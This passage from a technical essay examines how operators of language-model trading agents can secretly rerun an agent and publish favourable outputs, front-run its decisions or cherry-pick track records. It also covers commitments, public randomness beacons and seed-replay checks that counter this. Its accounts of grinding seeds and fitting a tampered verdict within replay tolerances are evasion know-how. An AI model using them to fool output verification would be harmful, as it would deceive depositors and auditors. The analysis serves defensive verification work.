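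An honest operator with the same holding would run the agent once and have a 5% chance of making $8,000, worth $400 on average. A dishonest operator who repeats the run until the agent recommends buying needs 20 runs on average, which cost $4. If they set a limit of 59 runs, they succeed 95% of the time and spend at most $11.80. Their average gain is about $7,600, nineteen times the honest operator's.

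The operator can afford to look for much rarer decisions. Another run is worth paying for as long as $p$ times $8,000 is more than 20 cents, or $p$ is above one in 40,000. The next table shows what happens if the operator keeps running the agent until it recommends buying.

| Chance of "buy" per run | Average gain from one honest run | Average cost of the search | Average gain after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
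| 5% | $400 | $4 | $7,996 |
| 1% | $80 | $20 | $7,980 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $200 | $7,800 |
| 0.01% | $0.80 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Time is the more likely constraint. Grigor and colleagues found that five commercial models took an average of 0.75 to 4.6 seconds to respond to short calls. At 4.6 seconds each, 59 calls made one after another take less than five minutes. An agent that reads news and calls several tools might need minutes for each run, but the operator can start many runs at once.

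The depositors pay for part of this gain. Suppose the fund spends $150,000 on the token at an average of 5% above the earlier price. If the price then falls back to its earlier level, the fund loses about $7,100.

The example depends heavily on the token being thinly traded. If the fund bought $150,000 of Bitcoin, the price would barely move and the operator would gain nothing. A large fund, or one with many followers, can move bigger markets. The operator also can't force a purchase every week, because the fund would fill up with the token. If they forced one in four weeks of the year, the fund would make about six purchases instead of the expected two or three. Without manipulation, a 5% weekly chance would produce six or more purchases in fewer than one year in twenty. A depositor who knew the 5% figure might therefore become suspicious, but few would know it.

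### Trading ahead of the decision

An operator can also profit without changing the agent's decision. They run the agent once, see that it recommends buying a token, and buy the token for themselves before publishing the decision. This is previewing, a form of front-running. The published decisions are the same ones an honest operator would have published, so even a perfect statistical test of them would not detect previewing.

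In the invented example, the agent would recommend buying two or three times a year. If each preview were also worth $8,000, the operator would make about $20,800 a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because an operator who only previews has to buy $200,000 of a thinly traded token between seeing the decision and publishing it, and their own buying will push up the price they pay. An operator who selects outputs can build up a position slowly, because they know they can produce the purchase later.

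Making the agent more repeatable reduces selection but makes previewing easier. The agents in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* would almost always give the same reply to the same prompt, so anyone with the model and the prompt could rehearse and learn the official answer in advance. The operator could rehearse at 8:55 with nearly final prices and have a good idea of the agent's 9:00 decision. With a less repeatable agent, a rehearsal shows only how likely each answer is, although the operator still sees the official answer first if it passes through their server.

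### Choosing a track record

The operator can also choose which agent the public sees. Suppose they start 64 agents with no skill, and each predicts every week whether a token will rise or fall. An agent has a one-in-64 chance of being right six times in a row, so on average one of the 64 will do so. If the agents' predictions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If one succeeds, the operator deletes the other 63 and invites deposits into it.

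The operator can guarantee success by also selecting outputs. In the first week, they rerun the 64 agents until 32 predict a rise and 32 predict a fall. Whichever happens, 32 agents are right, and the operator repeats the process with those. After six weeks, one agent remains with a perfect record. Because it made every prediction in advance and in a genuine run, timestamps and proofs of each run would only make the record more convincing.

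Natural variation between runs can produce an attractive record even with fewer agents. In the TradingAgents study, the Qwen version returned 18.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would average about 32%, well above the 19.1% from holding Google shares. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five runs of DeepSeek V3.2 at temperature zero ended the year with results ranging from a 10% gain to a 40% loss. An operator could publish only the run that gained 10% and describe the model as profitable.

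Fixing the settings doesn't prevent an operator from selecting a favourable result. One configuration in the TradingAgents study, with Qwen and seed 42, returned 28.2% every time. OwnYourAI labels that result cherry-picking. Although it is repeatable, presenting it as typical of the system would be misleading because other settings gave much lower returns.

The spread isn't always so large, and when records differ by only a percentage point, an operator has much less to gain from choosing among them. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran each of its trading agents three times in single-month tests, and the cumulative returns of its two simplest agents had standard deviations between about 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility* (2023) used language models to score news for a share-trading strategy. With LLaMA, the standard deviation of the total return rose from 0.25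 points at temperature zero to 2.72 at temperature 1, but with ChatGPT it stayed just under 0.9.

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, audited 30 studies of trading with language models and found that they generally described their agents' design more clearly than the assumptions behind their results. The audit checked for details such as trading costs, the timing of orders, and whether the researchers had released their code and prompts. Its list doesn't include the number of runs behind a reported return, which a reader would need to tell a typical result from the best of many.

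Live contests avoid part of the problem, because spectators see the losing agents too. Zhang and colleagues describe several that appeared in 2025 and 2026, including Alpha Arena, RockAlpha and LiveTradeBench, in which models trade on current market data. They also cite DeepFund, a live test of fund management in which even leading models lost money. If the organiser names the competitors in advance and the trades are public as they happen, nobody can choose the best of fifty past runs. A developer could still enter several contests and advertise only the one they won.

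A contest in which each model trades once also rewards luck. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 models each ran a simulated shop ten times. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, but it lost money in one of its ten runs. The published reliability of the ten-run average is 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies about 0.63 for a single run. Ranking these models after one run each would put some of them in the wrong order, and a developer could truthfully advertise that ranking.

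### Incidents involving real agents

Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X, is the only well-known case that clearly involves a person selecting among genuine outputs. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, has spoken openly about choosing among its possible continuations. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the AI wrote the posts but that Ayrey approved them. A note that X users attached to a post on 20 October 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), also describes the content as "curated and posted by its human creator".

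By contrast, Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, described the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". In the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey says that the investor Marc Andreessen checked privately whether Truth Terminal was truly autonomous before sending it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's request for comment. The Blockworks writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the agent towards Andreessen, but gave no evidence.

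On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to a new coin called GOAT. Ayrey says neither he nor the agent created it. The coin's total market value rose to nearly $300 million after Truth Terminal endorsed it, according to a Blockworks newsletter, and later to $800 million, according to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*.

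Ayrey also owned GOAT. IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* records that on 21 October he disclosed holding 1.25 million coins. He said he hoped to benefit from the coin, but that trading on his inside knowledge of how it worked would go against his integrity. At the price of 39 cents reported around that time, his holding was worth about $490,000. So Truth Terminal's developer approved its posts and owned a coin whose price depended partly on them. That gave him the opportunity and the incentive to select posts for profit, but none of these accounts shows that he did.

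The price also depended on whether buyers thought the AI was really writing. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that a spelling mistake in one post led traders to suspect, without proof, that a human had written it. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to 21 cents on 21 October, before partly recovering. Ayrey blamed the model, saying its spelling tends to get worse. The traders don't seem to have minded the approval step, which was already public.

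Protos reported that Ayrey had credited the agent with creating a website for GOAT and helping to register its domain name, but that the agent had done neither. If Protos is right, Ayrey credited the agent with a human's work, which is different from choosing among the agent's outputs.

Grigor and colleagues refer to more serious allegations from 2024. They write that developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, citing a post on X that claims to show messages written by a developer in the logging system of an agent called raiba ai. They state this as fact, but a social media post is weak evidence, so it is safer to treat the claim as an allegation of forgery. They also mention allegations that developers manipulated agents' outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments, again citing posts on X, including one from Ayrey's account about the Andreessen grant. Grigor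 and colleagues don't say whether the developers allegedly changed the prompts, wrote the outputs themselves or chose among several real ones.

The same paper cites ai16z, a project promoted as a venture fund led by an AI agent, as an example of an agent that the public is asked to regard as neutral. The project shows how developers sell the idea of an independent AI investor. The paper doesn't accuse ai16z's operators of manipulation, and ai16z isn't a known case of abuse.

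None of these accounts describes an operator secretly rerunning a financial agent and releasing the answer that suited their trades. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a selected output looks the same as an honest one. Forgery can leave a suspicious typo or a message in a log, but secret selection would probably be discovered only if somebody found records of the discarded runs, such as the model provider's bills, or if someone involved talked.

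## What do commitments fix, and who should supply the randomness?

If depositors can't detect discarded runs, the fund can try to make such runs useless. It would have to fix which run counts before anyone could know its output. This requires both commitments and randomness from outside the operator's control.

In a commit-reveal scheme, a party first publishes the hash of some data and a nonce, then later publishes the data and nonce themselves. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme in a network of machines that check one another's model runs. Each checker commits to its result before any checker reveals one, so a machine can't skip the work by copying another's result. The fund's depositors are instead worried about how the operator chose the data.

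### What each commitment leaves open

The fund could commit to its configuration, meaning the model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings. Grigor and colleagues' VET framework has a format for this, the Agent Identity Document. Their sample document names the model and its server, and gives hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity. An operator who published such a document couldn't add "prefer to sell" to the prompt, but could still run the declared agent ten times.

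The fund could also commit to the input, the seed or the output. Each commitment removes one of the operator's freedoms and leaves others.

| Commitment to | What it prevents | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Swapping the model or editing the prompt | Choose the input and seed, and repeat runs |
| Input | Switching to a later price snapshot | Repeat runs with new seeds |
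| Seed | Switching to another seed afterwards | Test seeds before committing |
| Output | Rewriting the verdict after the market moves | Read many verdicts before committing to one |

An output commitment doesn't stop the operator from choosing among several outputs. The fund might publish the hash of its verdict at 9:10 and reveal the verdict after the market closes. Depositors would then know that the operator didn't write it with hindsight, but the operator could have read ten verdicts by 9:10 and picked one. If nobody limits the number of commitments, the operator could also publish three hashes, one each for "buy", "hold" and "sell", and reveal only the verdict that turned out well.

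### Why the operator's own seed is worthless

Suppose the operator has Monday's final input at 8:50. They run the agent with seed 1, then seed 2, and so on, until seed 7 produces a sale. At 8:55 they publish the hash of seed 7, and at 9:00 they reveal the seed and run the agent in front of witnesses. It sells again. The commitment shows that the seed didn't change between 8:55 and 9:00, but the operator had already picked it for its output before publishing the hash.

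Deriving the seed from a hash of the input doesn't help if the operator controls any part of that input. They can add a blank line, get a new hash and try again. *Seal, Then Sample* measured a similar attack on spot checks that depend only on the prover's own commitment. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop with the small model GPT-2, because the attacker recomputed part of the commitment without rerunning the model. The fund's operator would need a full run for each attempt, but a cost of 20 cents a run would hardly deter them.

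Committing to the seed on Sunday evening, before Monday's prices exist, is somewhat better because the operator can then test seeds only on guessed prices. But if Monday's prices are close to the guess, a seed that made the agent sell in the test may well do so again. Hashing the seed together with the real prices would remove this advantage, as long as the operator couldn't change even one digit of those prices. If the token is thinly traded, though, the operator could change the last digit with one small trade.

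### A sound order for one decision

The operator has to give up the choice of input before the randomness exists, and the randomness has to come from somewhere else. For the fund, the order could be:

1. Weeks ahead, the fund publishes its configuration, its schedule of decision slots, the rule for collecting prices, and the source and exact time of the random value for each slot.
2. At 9:00 on Monday, the operator collects the input and registers its hash with outside parties, who record the time.
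3. Shortly afterwards, the source publishes a random value $R$ that the operator could not have foreseen.
4. Anyone can now derive the seed by hashing $R$ with the agent's identity, the slot and the committed input.
5. The operator runs the agent once with that seed, then publishes the input and the complete output.

In symbols, with $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining the pieces in an agreed format,

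$$\text{seed} = H(R \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{slot} \,\|\, H(\text{input}))$$

If the agent sells in 10% of runs on this input, it now sells with probability 10%, however many times the operator runs it. Runs with other seeds don't count, and repeating the run with the correct seed gives the same answer, except where rounding differences on real hardware change the output. Checking that the published text follows from the seed requires replaying the run or having a proof.

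The other parts of the hash stop the operator from reusing randomness. Without the agent's identity, an operator with 64 agents could give them all the same draws. Without the slot, the operator might reuse a value of $R$ that had produced a sale the previous Monday. The input ties the seed to one registered hash. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, trace this construction to the American standards agency NIST, which describes publishing a statement first and then hashing it with a later random value. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026), a different paper with a similar name, has both parties agree on a context, such as a session number and an identity. The verifier can also require that the sampling happen at or after a stated block of a blockchain.

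The order still leaves the operator some choice. If the rule requires only "current prices", the operator can test several price snapshots with random seeds and register the most favourable snapshot. The price rule therefore needs to specify the data source and the exact second at which it applies.

### What goes wrong if the input can still change

Suppose the fund skips the second step and lets the operator declare the input after $R$ appears. The operator can reorder the news items, calculate the new seed and run the agent, then do the same with another ordering. Each ordering has a different hash and so gets a fresh draw. Trying ten orderings therefore helps the operator as much as ten hidden runs. The published record would still look valid, because the seed follows from the correct $R$ and the declared input.

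Leaving the input out of the hash wouldn't fix this, because the operator would then know every random draw in advance and could search for an input that gives a favourable output with those draws. In the earlier three-token example, at temperature 1, "buy" covers draws from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.88 gives "buy". If slightly gloomier headlines moved the upper boundary from 0.910 to 0.870, the same draw would give "sell".

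Proving the order therefore requires evidence of when the operator fixed the input, because a hash does not show when it was made. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry for a closely related problem, in which the owner of a private dataset has to show auditors a random sample without choosing it. The owner registers a commitment to every item with several independent servers, and each server returns a signed receipt with the time of registration. A public source emits a random value every three seconds, and the value due two rounds after the commitment determines the sample.

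The owner writes the current round number into the commitment, which fixes the round that will pick the sample. A server must receive the commitment more than a second before that round, by the server's own clock. It must reject a late commitment rather than use the next round, because a network delay could otherwise give the owner two valid samples to choose between. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and artificial delays. When each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, a 1.5-second spread in arrival times made the servers disagree in about half the trials. When the commitment fixed the round, all 807 accepted submissions used the same round as their counterparts on other servers.

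A dishonest server could still accept a commitment after the random value was public and write an earlier time on the receipt. The relying party can protect itself by naming the servers in advance and requiring a receipt from every one, which works if at least one server is honest. The tests ran on local machines, so they provide little evidence about delays and clock errors across a real network.

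### One commitment per slot, and no second draw

The operator could register ten inputs for the same Monday, each with a different blank line, wait for $R$, run the agent on all ten, and show depositors only the receipt for the run in which it sold. Every receipt would be valid, and the operator would have registered every input before $R$ was available.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much this helps a dishonest data owner. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, a single honest draw misses all the bad items with probability 0.35. An owner who secretly registers five versions and keeps the best draw escapes detection with probability 0.88. To prevent this, NoCherry names each commitment by the owner's key, a stream and a sequence number, and has servers refuse a second commitment under the same name. For the fund, the name would consist of the agent and the slot. The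 rule fails if the operator can create a new agent after each unfavourable draw, so somebody has to link each agent to an accountable person or company.

The operator might also register one input, see the result and then claim that a server crashed. This excuse can be plausible, since 14 of 140 trials in Karamuk and colleagues' more reliable configuration failed to complete at all three servers. In their solution, the relying party asks the servers directly what they registered. If any of them holds a commitment under that name, the owner must produce the complete result or fail the audit. An honest owner therefore sometimes fails because of somebody else's broken server.

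The slot's rules also have to specify what happens to the fund's money when no decision arrives. If the default is to hold, an operator who wants the fund to hold can suppress every decision they don't like. They can't force a sale this way, and the missed slots are visible, but the default still gives them an option that an honest agent wouldn't have given them.

A retry after a crash is harmless if it uses the same input and seed. *Seal, Then Sample* recommends binding retries to the original request, and warns that a new session number must not allow a new random draw. If each retry got a new seed, then even with a limit of three attempts, an output with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 27% chance of appearing at least once.

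Rinberg and colleagues, who check model outputs for stolen data, have to assume that nobody grinds seeds and that retries are bounded and auditable. They also assume that a trusted generator produces the random numbers and ties them to the request, and that settings such as temperature stay fixed for the session. If an attacker could choose seeds, they write, the guarantees would degrade sharply, because each token would still look normally likely. Yet in the worst case they describe elsewhere in the paper, outside users can choose seeds, settings and the number of requests, and the fund's operator is an outside user to a model provider.

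### A nonce from the relying party

The simplest outside source of randomness is the person who wants protection. In Solberg's Sable system, the server can't prepare a favourable seed because the seed depends on the client's nonce, but it can still refuse requests until it receives a nonce that gives a favourable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only after the server has committed to answering.

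This protects a client from a server. In the fund's case the operator is the client, and the provider may be honest. Even then, the operator can send the same prompt with ten of their own nonces and receive ten answers, each with a valid proof. No refusals occur, so counting refusals would not detect this. For the nonce to protect depositors, someone other than the operator has to supply it, and the fund's rules must accept only one nonce per slot.

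A depositor could supply the nonce. But a depositor who wants the fund to sell, and who has the model and the input, can try nonces until one produces that result, just as the operator would with seeds. Committing to the nonce before anyone knows the input would largely prevent this, though the other depositors would still have to trust that the chosen one isn't working with the operator. Karamuk and colleagues make a similar point about TRUCE, an earlier auditing system in which the auditor picks the sample, so nobody else can check that the choice was random.

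Whoever supplies the nonce should have no stake in the decision, or should have to commit to its value before seeing the input. The operator must not be able to ask for another nonce.

### Tossing a coin together

If the operator and depositor don't trust each other, they can generate the randomness jointly. Manuel Blum's coin-flipping protocol does this with a commitment. The operator commits to a bit, the depositor replies with their own bit, and the operator opens the commitment. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The result is fair as long as at least one of them chose at random and both finish. The same method works for long nonces.

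However, the operator learns the result first. Suppose they want a 1. When the depositor's bit makes the result 0, the operator claims their computer has crashed. If the depositor then tosses a coin alone to keep the fund running, the operator gets a 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ instead of one half. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping* (2021) accordingly lists Blum's protocol as having a bias of 1/4.

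Exchanging more messages reduces the bias but can't eliminate it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that any two-party protocol of this kind has an efficient attack in which one party follows all the instructions but may stop early. As *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) restates the theorem, the attack shifts the other party's result by at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4r+1}$$

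where $r$ is the number of rounds and $\gamma$ measures how reliably two honest parties end up with the same bit. Ten rounds leave a bias of at least $\gamma/41$, and a hundred rounds at least $\gamma/401$.

Cleve's limit holds because each party needs a backup bit at every moment, in case the other disappears. The two backup bits are independent before the first message and must agree at the end, so at least one message must bring them noticeably closer, by around $1/r$ or more. The party that benefits from that message first can check its own backup bit and stop if it dislikes the result, which leaves the other with an older and less closely related bit. Moran, Naor and Segev later found a protocol whose bias also shrinks in proportion to $1/r$, so Cleve's limit is close to the best possible.

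The theorem assumes that the honest party must produce a bit even if the other party stops. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) points out that protocols with negligible bias exist under standard assumptions if an abort is allowed to leave the honest party with no result. This is a good reason for the fund to treat an abandoned draw as a failed slot instead of drawing again, although the operator can still make a slot fail.

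### Beacons and the last revealer

A larger group doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose twenty people commit to numbers, reveal them one after another, and hash all the revealed numbers together. The last person sees the other nineteen numbers and can calculate the result with and without their own. They can then reveal their number or stay silent, depending on which result they prefer, so a 10% chance of a sale becomes 19%.

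Some blockchains have this weakness. In Ethereum's scheme, called RANDAO, the computers that propose blocks take turns mixing a value into the shared randomness. Each proposer's value is predetermined, so they can't grind it, but they can skip their block and leave the value out. Somebody who controls the last three turns before the fund's draw can choose from up to eight results, which would raise a 10% chance to 57%. A proposer who skips a block loses the reward for it, but that may be little compared with a trade worth thousands of dollars. The fund's operator would have to control those turns or pay somebody who does.

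A randomness beacon such as drand avoids the last-revealer problem by using a threshold signature. A group of independent organisations, the League of Entropy, shares a signing key so that any large enough subset can sign the current round number. The signature is the same whichever members take part, and its hash is the random value. A member therefore can't change the value by staying silent, as long as enough others respond. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol uses a drand network called quicknet as its public source.

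The remaining risk is that enough members collude to reach the threshold. They could compute the value early, though they couldn't choose it, since each round has only one valid signature. An operator who got the value from them before 9:00 could try different inputs and register one that gave a favourable output.

The fund also has to name the beacon round in advance. If the operator can pick any round from the past half-minute, they have about ten draws to choose from. Grigor and colleagues' framework also doesn't stop a host from presenting an old proof as new, and they suggest drand as a remedy. A decision whose seed depends on Monday's beacon value can't have come from a run the previous week.

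### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) works like a hash that only one party can compute but anyone can check. For any input $x$, the owner uses a secret key to compute a value $y$ and a short proof. Anyone can use the proof and the matching public key to check that $y$ is the correct value for $x$, and no other value will pass. Until the owner publishes $y$, it looks random to everybody else.

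*VeriLLM* uses VRFs to decide which machines take part and which of the model's internal values they must reveal, so that the scheduler can't steer the checks. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) applies a VRF to the model itself, using some of the random values to slightly disturb the prompt's numerical representation and others to choose tokens. The prompt and the random values together determine the output, at least in the deterministic setup the paper used with GPT-2.

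If $x$ is only the slot number, an operator with their own VRF key can't lie about the value for Monday's slot, but can calculate it months in advance and so knows the seed before choosing the input. They could also generate many keys and register the one whose future values suit them best. Both attacks are prevented if the operator registers the key first and $x$ includes the committed input and a later beacon value.

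| Source | Who could exploit it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own seed | The operator, by grinding | Nobody |
| One depositor's nonce | That depositor, or an operator working with them | Mainly that depositor |
| Two-party coin toss | Either party, by stopping early | The two parties |
| Group reveal, as in RANDAO | Whoever reveals last | Anyone |
| Threshold beacon | Colluding members, by computing values early | Anyone |
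| Operator's VRF on a beacon value | The operator, by seeing the value first or withholding it | Anyone, once the operator publishes the proof |

For a fund with many depositors, a threshold beacon is the best default. It doesn't require them to agree on a trustworthy person, and depositors who join later can check old decisions.

### Stale prices and predictable trades

The input must be final before the randomness appears, so the agent always decides on slightly old information. With NoCherry's timing, the random value arrives three to six seconds after the commitment. Grigor and colleagues' demonstration trading agent took about 5.8 seconds to reach a decision with notarised records of its model calls. Adding the two delays makes the prices roughly 9 to 12 seconds old when the order goes out.

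This hardly matters for a weekly decision. If a token's price follows a random walk and typically moves by 1% in an hour, it typically moves by about 0.05% in ten seconds and about 0.4% in ten minutes. A longer gap causes fewer failed slots because registrations have more time to arrive, but even a ten-second gap is too long for an agent that trades every few seconds. The fund can cancel orders when the price has moved too far, provided it sets the limit in advance. If the operator decides case by case, they regain the power to drop decisions they dislike.

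Public randomness could also let outsiders trade ahead of the fund. If the model and the input are public too, outsiders can only estimate the chance of a purchase, say 5%, before $R$ appears, but afterwards they can run the agent and calculate its exact decision. Somebody with faster hardware may finish before the fund does. If that person bought first and pushed the price up by 2%, a $150,000 order would cost the fund about $3,000 more for the same number of tokens.

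Hiding the input behind a commitment helps only if outsiders can't guess the input, and they can usually look up market prices. It is better for the operator to commit to a long secret number before $R$ appears and include that number in the hash that gives the seed. The operator can't choose the secret to get a favourable seed, because they don't yet know $R$, and outsiders can't compute the seed until the operator reveals the secret after the trade. A VRF key has the same effect without requiring a new secret for every slot.

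Either way, only the operator can see the decision early, and they could use it to trade ahead of the fund. Someone else could hold the secret instead. Rinberg and colleagues describe a strict version in which a separate trusted system keeps the key and releases the random number for each token only after the server has settled on the previous token. The operator then couldn't calculate the decision before the official run, but if that run takes place on their server, they will still see the decision before the depositors do.

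## Can re-running the model show that an output was not selected?

A seed from outside the operator's control helps only if somebody checks that the operator used it. Otherwise, the operator could run the agent with ten other seeds, publish the text that ends in "sell", and claim it came from the official seed. A checker who has the same model can test that claim by re-running the model with the official seed.

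### How a checker replays a finished text

One check is to run the agent again with the same input and seed and compare the two texts. They may not match even when the operator is honest, because a single different token can change everything the model writes after it.

The checker feeds the model the input followed by the whole published text, instead of generating a new text, and the model computes its scores for every position at once. At each position, the checker applies the sampler with the seed and sees whether it picks the published token. If it picks a different one, the checker records a mismatch and continues from the published token, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

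Checking an output takes less computation than generating it because the model can process all the positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the typical gain at three to five times as many tokens per second, and Rinberg and colleagues at three to ten times. Wang and colleagues claim a much larger gain for their VeriLLM network, with a check taking about 1% of the computation of the original run. They report 0.78% for a model with 7 billion parameters, although their timings give 33 milliseconds for the check and 1,278 for the run, which is 2.6%. The estimates probably differ because a busy server generates many replies at once and wastes less time on each, so checking saves less.

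Even at the least favourable of these rates, depositors could afford to check every decision. If a run costs 20 cents, a replay costs about 7 cents, so replaying a year of weekly decisions costs less than $4. Large services would check a random sample instead. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are bad, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one bad message. Sampling suits a service with millions of replies, but the fund makes only 52 decisions a year, and its operator may need to cheat only once, in the most profitable week.

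### Why honest runs differ

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but their results can still depend on the order of addition, which varies with the server's load, the type of processor and the software.

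These differences usually don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is far enough ahead, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Karvonen and colleagues generated text on two types of processor, the A100 and the H200, and replayed it with the same seed. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of the tokens matched on either type. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost all tokens matched when generation and replay used the same H200 setup, but only 97% matched when the text came from an A100, and 95% when it came from different serving software. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Small numerical differences can change which sub-networks are used, and so can the other requests in the batch.

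Engineers can remove the variation on fixed hardware. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab on batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order however busy the machine is. A checker with the same setup can then require the re-run output to match exactly. The almost perfectly repeatable replies in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* show that such software works in practice on local hardware.

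Exact repetition makes runs somewhat slower, because the routines can't switch to whichever order of addition is fastest at that moment. It also requires the operator and the checker to use the same type of processor and the same software, which a company with many different types of machine may find unacceptable. The fund has little reason to refuse, since even if exact repetition doubled the price of a run, each weekly decision would cost 40 cents instead of 20.

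### What a fingerprint of the model's internal values proves

Checkers who can't reproduce a run exactly have to decide which differences to tolerate. One approach is to compare the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before its scores. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer after every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the text through the model again and looks for the same values. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix known to both sides, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

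These fingerprints are very good at detecting a swapped model. Activation-DiFR distinguished a full-precision model from one whose weights had been rounded to four bits, using two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sample from the swapped model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sample from the full-precision model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

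However, as Rinberg and colleagues also point out, a matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model sampled it. The fund's operator could type "Sell the whole position by noon", run the declared model over the sentence and publish a fingerprint that passes the check.

That calculation doesn't use the seed, so a fingerprint can't show which seed the operator used either. Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this. When they generated text with the wrong seed and allowed at most 1% false alarms, Activation-DiFR scored 0.506 with 16 tokens, barely better than chance.

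Karvonen and colleagues defend fingerprints by arguing that a provider who secretly serves a cheaper model would also have to run the expensive one to produce its fingerprint, and so would save nothing. This argument doesn't apply to the fund's operator, who isn't trying to save money on computing and is willing to pay to run the right model ten times to get a favourable output.

### Comparing each token with the seed

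A checker could also test whether the published text is statistically normal for the model, for example by measuring how improbable its tokens are on average under that model. This test needs no seed but is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a four-bit model until its output matched the full model's on this measure, after which the test did little better than chance. The test is useless against selection even without such tricks, because the operator's chosen answer is an ordinary sample from the right model.

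Token-DiFR uses the seed. It assumes the Gumbel-max sampler, whose noise the checker can regenerate exactly from the seed. If $z_i$ is the checker's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, the published token $t$ gets the margin

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The margin is zero when the published token is the one the seed produces. It is small when the published token nearly tied with the seed's token, and large when it was far from being chosen with that seed. The checker caps extreme values and averages the margins over many tokens.

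Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Model rounded to four bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 |

A one-word verdict is therefore far too short to test. The fund would have to publish the agent's full reasoning, where a few hundred tokens should expose a wrong seed. The figures may be slightly optimistic for a single decision, because each batch mixed tokens from many replies, and tokens from the same reply are less independent of each other.

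The test needs so many tokens because most tokens don't depend on the seed, so they give no evidence about which seed was used. After "the price of", for example, almost any noise gives the same next word. With the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's still matched.

An operator could also follow the official seed for the whole text except the last word, which gives the verdict. Suppose the scores are 2 for "hold", 1 for "buy" and 0 for "sell", the temperature is 1, and the seed's noise is 0.4, −0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.4, 0.7 and 1.2, so the correct output is "hold". If the operator publishes "sell", that token has a margin of 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Averaged over 300 tokens, this is only 0.004, which a checker might miss, so the checker should also examine the verdict separately. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, 99.9% of tokens had a margin of 0.12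 or less, so a margin of 1.2 on the verdict would be strong evidence of tampering. The evidence is weaker when the hardware doesn't match. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100, 1% of honest tokens had margins above 0.61 and 0.1% had margins above 4.02.

Replay also requires the checker to copy the sampler exactly. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running models locally, which skips the random draw when its filters leave only one possible token. A checker who draws a number there will use the wrong random numbers for the rest of the text. Many services also speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Both papers sketch how a checker could handle this, but neither tested it.

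### How much freedom the tolerance leaves

A checker who tolerates rounding errors will also accept an operator's deliberate changes if they look like rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much freedom this gives the operator. Their fixed-seed sampling likelihood is the probability that an honest run with a given seed would produce a given token, allowing for numerical noise.

In the earlier example, "hold" covers draws from 0 to 0.665 and "buy" covers draws from 0.665 to 0.910. Suppose the seed gives a draw of 0.660. The checker centres a narrow bell curve on 0.660 and measures how much of it falls in each token's range. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 69% falls on "hold" and 31% on "buy", so the checker has to accept either. If the draw were 0.42, "buy" would have practically no chance, and the checker could reject it.

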